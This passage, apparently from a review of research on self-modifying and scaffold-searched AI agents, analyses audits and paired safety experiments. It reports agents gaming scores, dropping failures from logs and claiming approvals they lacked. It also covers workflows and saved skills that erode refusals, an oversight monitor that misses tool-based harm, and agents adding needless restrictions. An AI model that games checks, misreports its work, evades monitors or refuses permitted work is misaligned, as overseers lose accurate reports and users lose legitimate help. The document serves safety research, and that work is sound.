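About 48% of clean iterations would then count as tampered. With 15 benign edits per iteration, the share would be about 62%, close to the DGM's 63.1%. Some of the DGM findings may still be real, but we can't read the table's percentages as the share of iterations with a real fault unless we know how many edits each iteration contained and how Luna performs on them.

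The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how common faults are. If 50 of 1,000 edits were faulty, Luna would find about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 60 of the 950 benign edits, so most of its flags would be false. If 200 were faulty, it would find about 150 and wrongly flag about 50, so three-quarters of its flags would be correct. The true proportion of faulty edits in these runs is unknown.

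The 6.3% false-flag rate may be too high for real code, because Wang and colleagues designed the planted benign edits to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits are probably easier to clear. It may also be too low, because the test did not count mistaken flags elsewhere in the same recorded change. Errors may also cluster, for instance if Luna wrongly flags every line that touches a particular logging function. Clustering would leave the average number of false flags unchanged but concentrate them in fewer iterations.

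Luna also misses about a quarter of the planted faults, so the counts leave out some real problems as well as including false ones. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a sample of Luna's flags on real changes and describe the check in their supplementary materials, but the main paper gives no error rate from it.

The comparison between systems has a similar weakness, because some of the gap between 84.6% and 18.3% may come from the size of the changes. ADAS writes a new agent in every iteration, whereas an AFlow step may change only part of a workflow. A longer change gives an agent more chances to introduce a fault and the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm.

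The results from these five systems differ too much for any single rate to be applied to a sixth. The base model also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the DGM's edits, and a newer model might make fewer careless mistakes or find more ways to exploit a score. To learn the rate in a new system, a developer has to audit that system's runs.

### Findings that stay in the lineage

A faulty edit in an abandoned version doesn't affect users of the final agent, so Wang and colleagues identified the best agent at each iteration by the system's own criterion, traced its parents back to the start, and counted the findings along that line. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM. Some of the findings in both systems came from the first ten iterations and remained through runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

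The longer runs also had more time to accumulate findings. The other systems with traceable lineages ran for 20 iterations or fewer, and several of their final agents had no findings.

False flags accumulate in the same way. If the path to the best agent contains 60 benign edits, Luna would flag almost four of them on average, about as many flagged edits as the DGM's best agents contained. We therefore can't infer from the counts how many real faults these agents had. The counts still show that early edits can survive later rounds. Someone who compares the final agent only with its immediate parent would miss the flagged edits from the first rounds, because both versions contain them.

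Selection can spread a fault that raises the score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a paper about a system called Vesper, notes that a candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that most later candidates descend from it. In Vesper, a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and the search does not use a candidate as a parent if the agent judges that its code exploits the scoring.

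A fault that selection does not favor can also persist if it appears in the same version as a useful new tool, because descendants inherit both. Wang and colleagues count findings along the winning paths, which shows that faults persist but not why. To tell whether selection favored a fault, an auditor would also need the findings for each edit in the branches that the search abandoned.

### The developers' finding of no harmful behaviour

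Zhang and colleagues report "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents that the DGM generated. Luna flagged 63.1% of the DGM's iterations, which does not contradict that report because the two concern different things.

Suppose a child agent leaves crashed runs out of its performance log. An auditor should flag the edit that caused this because it makes the log incomplete, even if it was an ordinary programming mistake. Inside a sandbox, the edit harms nobody and nothing about it suggests malice, so the DGM's developers could read it and correctly report that they had found no harmful behaviour.

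Their statement is limited because it rests on monitoring the agents' performance and code changes, and a damaging edit can look harmless, as the marker case shows. Zhang and colleagues also claim only that the modifications focused "primarily" on coding ability. Sakana AI writes that they focused "solely" on it, which is hard to reconcile with the removed markers described on the same page.

The audit and the developer's code review could both miss the kind of safety regression that matters most to users. An edit that touches no score, record or protected file might still make an agent more likely to obey an instruction planted in a web page. That edit would pass the audit, and its code might look harmless to a developer. Developers still need to test how the agent behaves, although reading the code can suggest which behaviour to test.

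The findings can still matter for safety indirectly. If an edit makes the saved score wrong, the search may choose the wrong parent. If it removes failures from the log, a reviewer who relies on that log will underestimate the agent's mistakes. Developers therefore need to keep at least one copy of the results where the agent's code can't alter it.

### What searches change in evolved programs

A larger set of records comes from searches that improve a program, such as a method for packing circles, while the agent that writes it stays the same. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 such runs, which covered four search frameworks, 16 tasks and five language models and produced more than 10,000 programs. The results may not carry over to scaffolds, but the loops are similar, and the runs show how language models edit code when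 a score guides them.

About 30% of the lines that these searches added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations. Removing harmful code from a scaffold once may therefore not be enough, because the proposer may write it again a few rounds later. A reviewer who rejects an edit should keep a test that detects its return.

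Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine types. The most common was tuning numerical settings. To test what tuning alone could achieve, they took 36 programs from partway through various runs and adjusted only their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using 24 trials for each program. This improved 22 of them. In 15 cases they compared the tuned program's score with the original run's final best score, and in 13 of those the tuned program matched or beat it. On these mathematical tasks, many of the later rounds apparently achieved little more than tuning alone could.

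Although each run had 100 iterations, the path from the starting program to the best one had a median length of six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests. If scaffold searches behave the same way, a reviewer could read every edit that led to the agent under review, even when reading the whole archive would be impractical.

For the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on the private tests that the contest organisers use. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

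Outright gaming occurs in these searches too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used the program-search system AlphaEvolve, quotes one user whose search defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. The study also reports that a separate agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. This caught many common problems, but new forms of gaming still often emerged during searches.

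Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a search can be repeated. They took 36 points where a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost always wrote a working program, but it was almost never the same one. The new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. A safety test on one result therefore doesn't cover the code from a repeated search, even if the prompt is the same and the scores are similar, so the developer has to test the version that people will use.

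### Why the records rarely identify a cause

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that, of all the types of edit, those that added or removed an outside software library were most strongly associated with a higher score, with odds of improvement 3.58 times as high. The library may not have caused the improvement, because about two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, and one of the clearest library edits also replaced most of the algorithm. The result is based on only 104 edits, and library edits were the one category in which the model's labels did not reliably agree with a human's.

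The same difficulty arises when behaviour improves. The 2026 paper *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* followed a lineage of agents descended from a research agent called AIDE and tested three of them for score gaming. The test used 38 cases of writing fast low-level code, a type of task that the search had not used for selection. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of cases, a later version in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. A human-designed version did so in 39%.

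Here a behaviour that the search did not score improved, whereas the argument about costly safeguards suggests it would get worse. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 cases. The drop from first to last is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The paper does not identify which rewrites caused the decline, so the decline may have come from selection or from edits the proposer tends to make regardless of what the score rewards.

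## Experiments comparing agents before and after modification

Since 2025, several research groups have run the same safety tests on agents before and after automated changes. In some experiments, a search rewrote the agent's workflow or whole scaffold to raise a score. In others, the agent changed its own instructions, tools or notes while working through a series of tasks, without competition between versions.

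### A workflow that stopped refusing

The clearest result for a workflow comes from AFlow, which searches over arrangements of model calls. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the base model. The starting workflow called the model once and returned its answer. After 20 iterations, they took the workflow with the best HumanEval score and tested both it and the starting workflow on RedCode-Gen, a safety test containing 160 requests to write harmful software.

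After optimisation, the workflow's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The search had used only harmless exercises, and the model's weights had not changed.

The optimised workflow looks harmless too. It uses the model to generate three independent solutions, and an "ensemble" step then selects one. Shao and colleagues examined the outputs and found that this step could favour a more detailed but more dangerous solution. In one case, it selected a program with full communication code over one that only printed a simulated exchange with an attacker's server.

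Choosing among attempts can remove refusals even if no single attempt becomes less cautious. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens with probability

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

This estimate is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, which would leave more refusals than the estimate predicts. The calculation still suggests that the drop in refusals depends heavily on the base model. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would refuse about 97% after three independent attempts.

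The DGM's search added a similar step to its best agent. Such an edit gives a developer a specific reason to repeat the refusal tests, even if the new code contains no reference to safety.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the workflow by telling the ensemble step to pay attention to safety. The attack success rate fell only to 77.5%, and the refusal rate rose to 13.1%. Their experiment covers one search with one base model, and another run of AFlow might have produced a workflow without an ensemble step. They also tested only the first and last workflows, so their results don't show at which iteration the refusals disappeared.

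### Unsafe tools without a baseline

The same paper reports high rates of unsafe behaviour in agents that write and reuse their own tools. Shao and colleagues built 25 cases, each with two similar tasks. In one case, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save the code as a tool. It then receives another archive, which might contain a file path leading outside the chosen folder. A safe agent would check for this before unpacking.

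Across eight base models, the agents behaved unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. (The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but 76.0% was the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) The saved tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually because it skipped a check between steps. A scan of the tool's code would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe cases.

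These figures do not establish a regression, because no agent attempted the second task without the saved tool. An agent that wrote fresh code for the second archive might have made the same mistake just as often. The researchers would have to give the second task to the same agent with an empty tool store to measure the effect of tool reuse.

Another experiment tested whether agents would reject malicious code in tools from the internet. The researchers hid harmful code in eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was 7.28%. It rose to 69.0% when that model was instructed to assess the project's safety first. The experiment is strong evidence of a weakness in agents that collect tools, but it also didn't compare the agents with an earlier version.

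### Functionality and secure code

Results are more mixed for writing secure code, which is closer to an agent's ordinary work than refusing a request. Yu and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with functionality as the only score and measured security before and after. They used SecRepoBench, which asks for missing code in real repositories, and BaxBench, which asks for complete server programs. Both benchmarks use working exploits to test the security of the resulting code. One group of held-out tasks was similar to the search tasks, and the other came from a different distribution, such as unfamiliar kinds of crash.

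| Tasks | Functionality before → after | Security before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, search set | 66.7% → 73.3% | 56.7% → 60.0% |
| SecRepoBench, similar held-out tasks | 73.3% → 73.3% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| SecRepoBench, unfamiliar held-out tasks | 70.0% → 70.0% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
| BaxBench, search set | 60.7% → 71.4% | 50.0% → 53.6% |
| BaxBench, similar held-out tasks | 62.4% → 64.3% | 50.0% → 53.6% |
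| BaxBench, unfamiliar held-out tasks | 57.1% → 60.7% | 46.4% → 39.3% |

Security rose slightly on the search tasks, although nobody had asked for it, but fell on the unfamiliar tasks. Each group has only 28 or 30 tasks, so a single task is worth more than three percentage points. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces randomness between runs but does not add tasks. The declines could easily be due to which tasks were in each group.

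The functionality column also shows that the search did not make the agent any better at its job on the held-out SecRepoBench tasks. The agent had mostly adapted to the search set, so the security results on the held-out tasks don't show what happens when an agent really improves. They still give a reason to run security tests on tasks the search never used, since the search tasks alone would have suggested a small gain.

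When the search also rewarded security, the two properties often improved together. In a simplified version of their method, one scaffold gained 13.3 points in functionality and 20.0 points in security on the SecRepoBench search tasks. The full method raised security on the unfamiliar tasks from 46.7% to 66.7%, and functionality from 70.0% to 73.3%. Yu and colleagues had expected a conflict between the two objectives, but found that better scaffolds often improved both. (The perfect-score variant described earlier shows that gains on the search set can be false.)

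Functionality and security could also fall together. On SecRepoBench, a scaffold that Meta-Harness had evolved on BaxBench scored 50.0% for functionality and 43.3% for security, while the original agent scored 66.7% and 56.7%. One explanation is that both depend on running the program, reading its errors and fixing the problems they reveal, so a scaffold that supports this work well will help with both.

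An earlier search, Rosser and Foerster's *AgentBreeder* (2025), also scored multi-agent scaffolds on capability and safety benchmarks together. It reported better safety results without a loss of capability. It also ran searches with deliberately harmful goals, which differ from accidental regressions.

### Looking for failures that only the evolved agent makes

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest paired comparison. Its agents are personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of email, calendars, messages, and financial and health records. An agent works through a series of ordinary tasks and receives feedback on how well it completed them. After each task, it can edit one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off editing and give the same safety tests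 to the changed agent and to a paired agent that never edited its scaffold.

One edit closely resembles the approval example in the discussion of *Self-Harness*. While evolving, an agent built on Kimi K2.5 added an instruction to assume standard delegation thresholds and note the source of the authority when a task needs approval. The rule had helped the agent finish earlier tasks. In a later test, the agent had to write an email telling a vendor coordinator that a record was still awaiting follow-up. Because of the rule, it prepared a detailed packet that claimed internal approvals were complete, although approval was missing.

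Das and colleagues tested three base models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. They developed the tests by repeatedly rewriting candidate tasks, and they recorded how both agents did on 3,435 candidates:

| | Unmodified agent safe | Unmodified agent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolved agent safe** | 2,088 | 242 |
| **Evolved agent unsafe** | 514 | 591 |

The evolved agents failed on 1,105 candidates (32.2%) and the unmodified agents on 833 (24.3%). The most informative candidates are those on which only one agent failed. The evolved agent failed on 514 of these and the unmodified agent on the other 242.

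The researchers were looking for failures, so these counts are not failure rates for ordinary use. For each behaviour they studied, they ran 12 candidate tasks for the evolution stage and 12 candidate safety tests, once each. They then kept five evolution tasks that had led to an edit of the intended part of the scaffold and five safety tests that the unmodified agent had passed.

An automated procedure then rewrote the tasks one at a time, for up to five rounds each. It searched for wording of the evolution tasks that led the agent to make an edit relevant to the targeted safety behaviour, and for wording of the safety tests on which the evolved agent failed and the unmodified agent stayed safe. A language model also had to judge that an earlier edit had contributed to the failure.

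On the 720 final tests, the evolved agents failed 43.9% of the time. The unmodified agents never failed, but that is a result of how the tests were chosen. An assistant that causes harm on one ordinary request in a thousand could also fail 43.9% of tests chosen this way. Das and colleagues compare their procedure to red teaming, in which testers search for any way to make a system fail, and they acknowledge that the failures they found may not be representative.

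The imbalance between 514 and 242 is still evidence that the edits mattered. If the evolved and unmodified agents were equally safe, rewording a task could make one fail alone more often than the other only by chance. This assumes that the counted runs were separate from those used to choose the tasks. The reported p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ is probably too small, because many candidates are rewrites of the same test and an agent with one bad rule can fail on all of them. But the excess of 272 failures is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

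Of the 756 candidates on which only one agent failed, the unmodified agent failed on 242, about a third. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a single test that the unmodified agent passes and the modified agent fails is weak evidence of a regression. A reviewer needs repeated runs or many different tests.

In the final tests, agents that edited their tools and skills failed most often (55.8%), followed by those that edited instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). These percentages partly reflect how well the procedure found failures of each kind, so they do not establish that tools and skills are the most dangerous part to edit. Kimi K2.5 had the highest failure rate of the three models, at 60.8%, but it also rewrote the tasks and judged the results for all three, and its rewrites may have been more likely to make it fail than the other two.

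There is separate evidence that faults in tools are harder to notice. The researchers built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before an answer went out. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs from agents with edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% from agents with edited tools. An agent can reason sensibly and then call a tool that leaks data. In one example, the agent had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

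Das and colleagues can attribute a failure only to the whole series of edits, because the paired agent has none of them. To attribute it to a single edit, they would need an agent that differs from the evolved one only in that edit, and they leave this to future work.

### Saved skills and stored experience

Some agents save what they learn from a task and retrieve it for later ones. The saved material becomes part of the scaffold and can change the agent's behaviour just as an edited prompt can, even though no search compares whole versions of the agent.

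In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, which are written procedures that an agent saves for reuse. They tested 21 combinations of four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods for writing and revising skills. Every combination used the same base model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent went through 25 sequences of tasks, each with nine malicious tasks and nine related benign ones. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three new benign tasks.

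Suppose a user asks an agent for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work) that sends private configuration files to an outside address. The agent complies and saves the procedure as the standard way to set up hooks. When someone asks only for the standard hooks in a later session, the agent sets up the leak again, even though the new request contains no attack.

All 21 combinations saved at least one unsafe skill, and 15 caused harm in the new session (14 according to a second judge model). The skill-writing method EvoSkill led to harm on 25.3% to 30.7% of the new tasks with every agent program. Another method, SkillOpt, wrote unsafe skills, but the main judge found that it caused no harm in the new session. Agents on OpenClaw never retrieved those skills. Reviewing only the saved files will therefore flag some skills that never affect behaviour, while a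 short behavioural test can miss a skill that the agent will retrieve later.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with benign ones, the average harm rate in the new session dropped from 13.1% to 1.5%. They conclude that malicious exposure caused the harm. A second experiment fits this less well because, for two of the combinations, the average harm rate was already 16.0% with no malicious tasks. It rose to 35.3% after three. Malicious tasks greatly increased the harm rate in both experiments, but the rate without them was much higher in the second.

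Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether stored summaries of benign tasks make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. The agents completed ordinary web or household tasks and stored a summary of what had worked. They then faced harmful requests with up to three relevant summaries in their prompts. Across seven base models and three safety benchmarks, the attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

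| Safety benchmark | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (harmful web tasks) | 6.0 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 17.0% → 23.0%) | 14.0 points (Qwen3-235B, 39.0% → 53.0%; Qwen3-32B, 62.0% → 76.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | 1.8 points (Qwen3-8B, 56.6% → 58.4%) | 6.7 points (GPT-4o, 56.9% → 63.6%) |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 3.3 points (Qwen3-235B, 25.3% → 28.6%) | 11.9 points (DeepSeek-V3.2, 24.5% → 36.4%) |

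Some of these increases are small, but the direction is consistent. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the longer prompt caused the increases. In a second set of runs, they removed the summaries and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 37.0% to 51.0% with the summaries, but only to 38.0% with the longer instructions. The other four models in this check also stayed within three percentage points of their starting rates on that benchmark when given the longer instructions.

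Length alone therefore does not explain the rise. Zhao and colleagues argue that the summaries describe how to carry out tasks but not when to stop, so they push the agent towards acting. The control supports this but does not quite prove it, because the extra system instructions differ from the summaries in more than one way and might have strengthened the agent's existing rules.

Stored strategies had a larger effect in an experiment by Shao and colleagues. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

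The base model in that experiment had refused almost everything, so a strong starting result does not rule out a later loss. A test that reports only refusals or only successful attacks would also give an incomplete picture of the damage. Refusals fell by 45 points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, because many of the newly accepted requests did not end in working harmful code.

### Needless restrictions and greater ability to do harm

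A modified agent can also become too cautious. Zhao and colleagues let some agents store experience from harmful tasks as well as benign ones. When the stored experience included refusals, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer benign tasks. A safety test containing only attacks would record this as an improvement. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes a related problem, where an automated process adds restrictions to prevent failures that never happened. These restrictions make the agent less useful without removing any known danger.

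To detect whether a modified agent refuses harmless requests, a reviewer needs benign requests that resemble harmful ones. An agent that has learned to refuse requests to delete other people's files should still delete a temporary file that its own user no longer wants.

An edit can also make an agent better at harmful work it was already willing to do. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports gains in hazardous cyber capability from scaffold search alone, with the base model unchanged. A test of dangerous capabilities that used an earlier scaffold may therefore understate what the current agent can do.

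Some of the rises in attack success rate described above are probably of this kind. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had turned from safe to unsafe. In some, the agent's earlier attempt had been harmless because it failed, and stored experience had just taught the agent the correct output format. This explained 38.9% of the cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the household benchmark and 9.1% on BrowserART.

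In the skill experiments, the share of malicious tasks that the agents completed during the learning stage rose in 17 of the 21 combinations that Mao and colleagues tested. For Claude Code with EvoSkill, it rose from 56.0% to 80.4%. Here too, the agents may have become more willing, more skilled, or both. Recording refusals separately from failed attempts would help to distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. Reverting one edit might restore a lost refusal, but a general gain in skill may be the improvement that the search was meant to produce.

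### Where the experiments agree and conflict

The experiments use different tests and different starting agents, so the sizes of their effects can't be ranked directly:

| Experiment | What changed | Earlier tasks | Safety result before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, by Shao and colleagues | Workflow | Benign | Refusals of harmful requests: 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Coding agent with memory, by Shao and colleagues | Stored strategies | Benign | Refusals of harmful requests: 99.4% → 54.4% |
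| Meta-Harness for functionality, by Yu and colleagues | Whole scaffold | Benign | Secure code on unfamiliar tasks: 46.7% → 43.3% and 46.4% → 39.3% |
| Personal assistants, by Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Benign, but chosen to produce relevant edits | Failures on candidate tests: 24.3% → 32.2% |
| Skill-writing agents, by Mao and colleagues | Saved skills | Half malicious | Harm on new benign tasks: near zero → 13.1% on average |
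| Agents with stored experience, by Zhao and colleagues | Notes from past tasks | Benign | Attack success rate: up by 1.8 to 14.0 points |

Benign tasks alone weakened safety in several of these experiments. Shao and Zhao and their colleagues made harmful requests and checked whether the agent carried them out. Mao and colleagues found a low harm rate after purely benign tasks, but their final tasks were ordinary requests, and they checked whether the agent did harm without being asked. An agent can become more compliant with harmful requests and still behave well on ordinary ones, so a review needs to test both.

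The assistants in the *SEABENCH* experiment caused harm on everyday tasks after benign experience. Such harm could still be rare in normal use, because the researchers had searched for tasks and edits that would produce it.

The AFlow result still conflicts with the joint gains in the scaffold experiments by Yu and colleagues, most likely because the two groups measured different behaviours. Secure code is part of good programming, so a scaffold that tests its work more carefully can improve both security and functionality. Refusing a harmful request adds nothing to a coding score, and a step that looks for the most complete answer makes refusals less likely. In the earlier breeding equation, $\beta$ may therefore be positive for secure code and negative for refusals, even within one agent. A good result on one of these behaviours does not justify skipping tests of the other.

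None of these comparisons isolates the effect of selection. The AFlow experiment tested no rejected workflows, and the agents that edited their own instructions or stored notes did not compete with other versions. The results from those agents show that automated changes can weaken safety even without selection between candidates. It is still unknown whether selecting for higher scores increases the loss of safety.

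## Experiments comparing human-designed scaffolds on safety tests

An automated search changes many parts of an agent at once, so its effect on safety is hard to trace. Scaffolds written by people allow a simpler comparison. Researchers can run the same safety test on one model in several scaffolds and measure how much the score changes.

### The same questions through four scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four safety benchmarks. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and statistical tests before collecting data. The paper lists the later departures from that plan, including a different statistical model and the addition of Mistral.

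The benchmarks measure different things:

- BBQ has 800 questions about social bias. Half of the passages don't contain the answer, and the correct choice is then to say so.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench has 500 requests. The model should answer the 375 harmless ones and refuse the other 125.
- A sycophancy test has 500 questions in which the user expresses an opinion. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply side with the user.

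Each model answered every question in four ways. In the direct condition, it received the question in a single call. In the ReAct condition, it worked step by step and could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent condition, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise once. In the map-reduce condition, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them separately and merged the answers.

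After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from the wrong Gemini model, so Gemini has results on only three benchmarks.

With all the benchmarks pooled, models called directly gave a safe response 75.9% of the time. The rate was almost the same under ReAct (75.1%) and the multi-agent scaffold (75.0%), but it dropped to 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance that a difference under 2 percentage points would be too small to matter for deployment. By that standard, the first two scaffolds were equivalent to direct calls and map-reduce was clearly worse. But Gringras warns that each benchmark defines "safe" differently, so the pooled rates are only a summary and the results for each benchmark matter more.

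### Gains and losses that cancel out

The multi-agent result shows why the warning matters. Under this scaffold, the TruthfulQA score rose from 83.5% to 87.6%. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.8% to 36.0%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. On BBQ, however, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the others.

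The average loss across the two halves of BBQ is about 7.6 points. The pooled loss is only 0.8 points because the other benchmarks offset the loss on BBQ. With twice as many BBQ questions in the pool, the same results would have produced a pooled loss of about 2.5 points, which is outside the margin. The finding that the multi-agent scaffold is equivalent to a direct call therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks.

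Map-reduce also had mixed effects, lowering the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points, to 64.2%, but raising the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. Some of that gain came from fewer needless refusals. GPT-5.2, for instance, wrongly refused 57.1% of harmless requests when called directly and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Three-quarters of the requests in this test are harmless, so the score can rise even if an agent refuses fewer harmful ones.

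Results also differed by model. The table shows each model's pooled safe-response rate for direct calls and the percentage-point change under each scaffold. The last column covers only the sycophancy test.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
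| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 points across all models combined, but on the same questions Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The benchmark share is large mainly because models do far worse on the sycophancy test than on BBQ, and the scaffold share is small partly because gains and losses cancel. Scaffolds can still make a large difference in individual cases. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

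### Changed behaviour or changed measurement

A safety score can fall because the agent behaves differently, because the scaffold presents the test differently, or because the scoring program misreads the answer. Gringras ran several further experiments to separate these causes.

Map-reduce changes how a question is presented to the model. Suppose a BBQ question offers the answers Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", and the last is correct. The model splits the question into sub-questions, and the calls that answer them usually don't receive the options. One of these calls may then name a person. The final call receives the original question and its options, but it also receives the misleading answer.

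To measure the effect, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers when called directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options therefore explain most of the drop for some models but not all. The cause of the remaining loss is uncertain, since restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways.

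The map-reduce agent does answer these questions worse. But people rarely include a list of possible answers in a request, so the part of the loss caused by missing options may not appear in ordinary use.

Another experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models gave safe answers more often in the open-ended version, by 19.6 percentage points on the sycophancy test and 4.8 on BBQ. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice (57.1% safe answers, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus was in the open-ended version (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring method may account for part of these gaps.

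Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. Under map-reduce, the scoring program found no valid choice in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses. Opus's loss is 14.7 points if those responses count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are excluded. The 14.7-point figure is more relevant to a deployed system that needs a usable answer. Excluding the unreadable responses gives a better measure of the model's own behaviour, although the remaining responses may not be typical.

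Scoring errors can reverse a result. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by keyword, which misclassified some long step-by-step answers. When a language model scored the same responses, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be false, reversed or exaggerated.

In a side experiment with three agent frameworks, the scoring program counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This inflated the gap between two frameworks on a factual test from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the error only by reading the raw answers. An automated edit that makes an agent wordier could produce the same kind of false regression.

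Some of the changes in scores were real. Gringras built three versions of a scaffold that each made four calls to the model and differed only in how strongly the instructions told it to check its answer. On BBQ, the mildest instructions changed accuracy by no more than 4 points for any model. The strongest instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). With these instructions, the models chose "unknown" on 31.6% of questions whose passage contained the answer, compared with 9.4% for direct calls. On TruthfulQA, strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score, by up to 18.7 points. These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests on them.

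### Configurations that reverse the order of models

A developer who uses a safety benchmark to choose between two models may care more about which one ranks higher than about their exact scores. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how easily that ranking changes. It ran three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks while varying the prompt template, the randomness of the model's output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. This gave 48 configurations for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth, CrowS-Pairs.

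For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each model scored higher. If model A wins $N_A$ of $N$ configurations and model B wins $N_B$, their measure of disagreement is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}.$$

A value of 0 means the order never reverses. On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair had a value of 0.479, so the model that won less often still won in 23 of the 48 configurations. At least one pair reversed on every benchmark, and all six orders of the three models appeared on XSTest. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the reversals as evidence that a harness affects the result of an evaluation.

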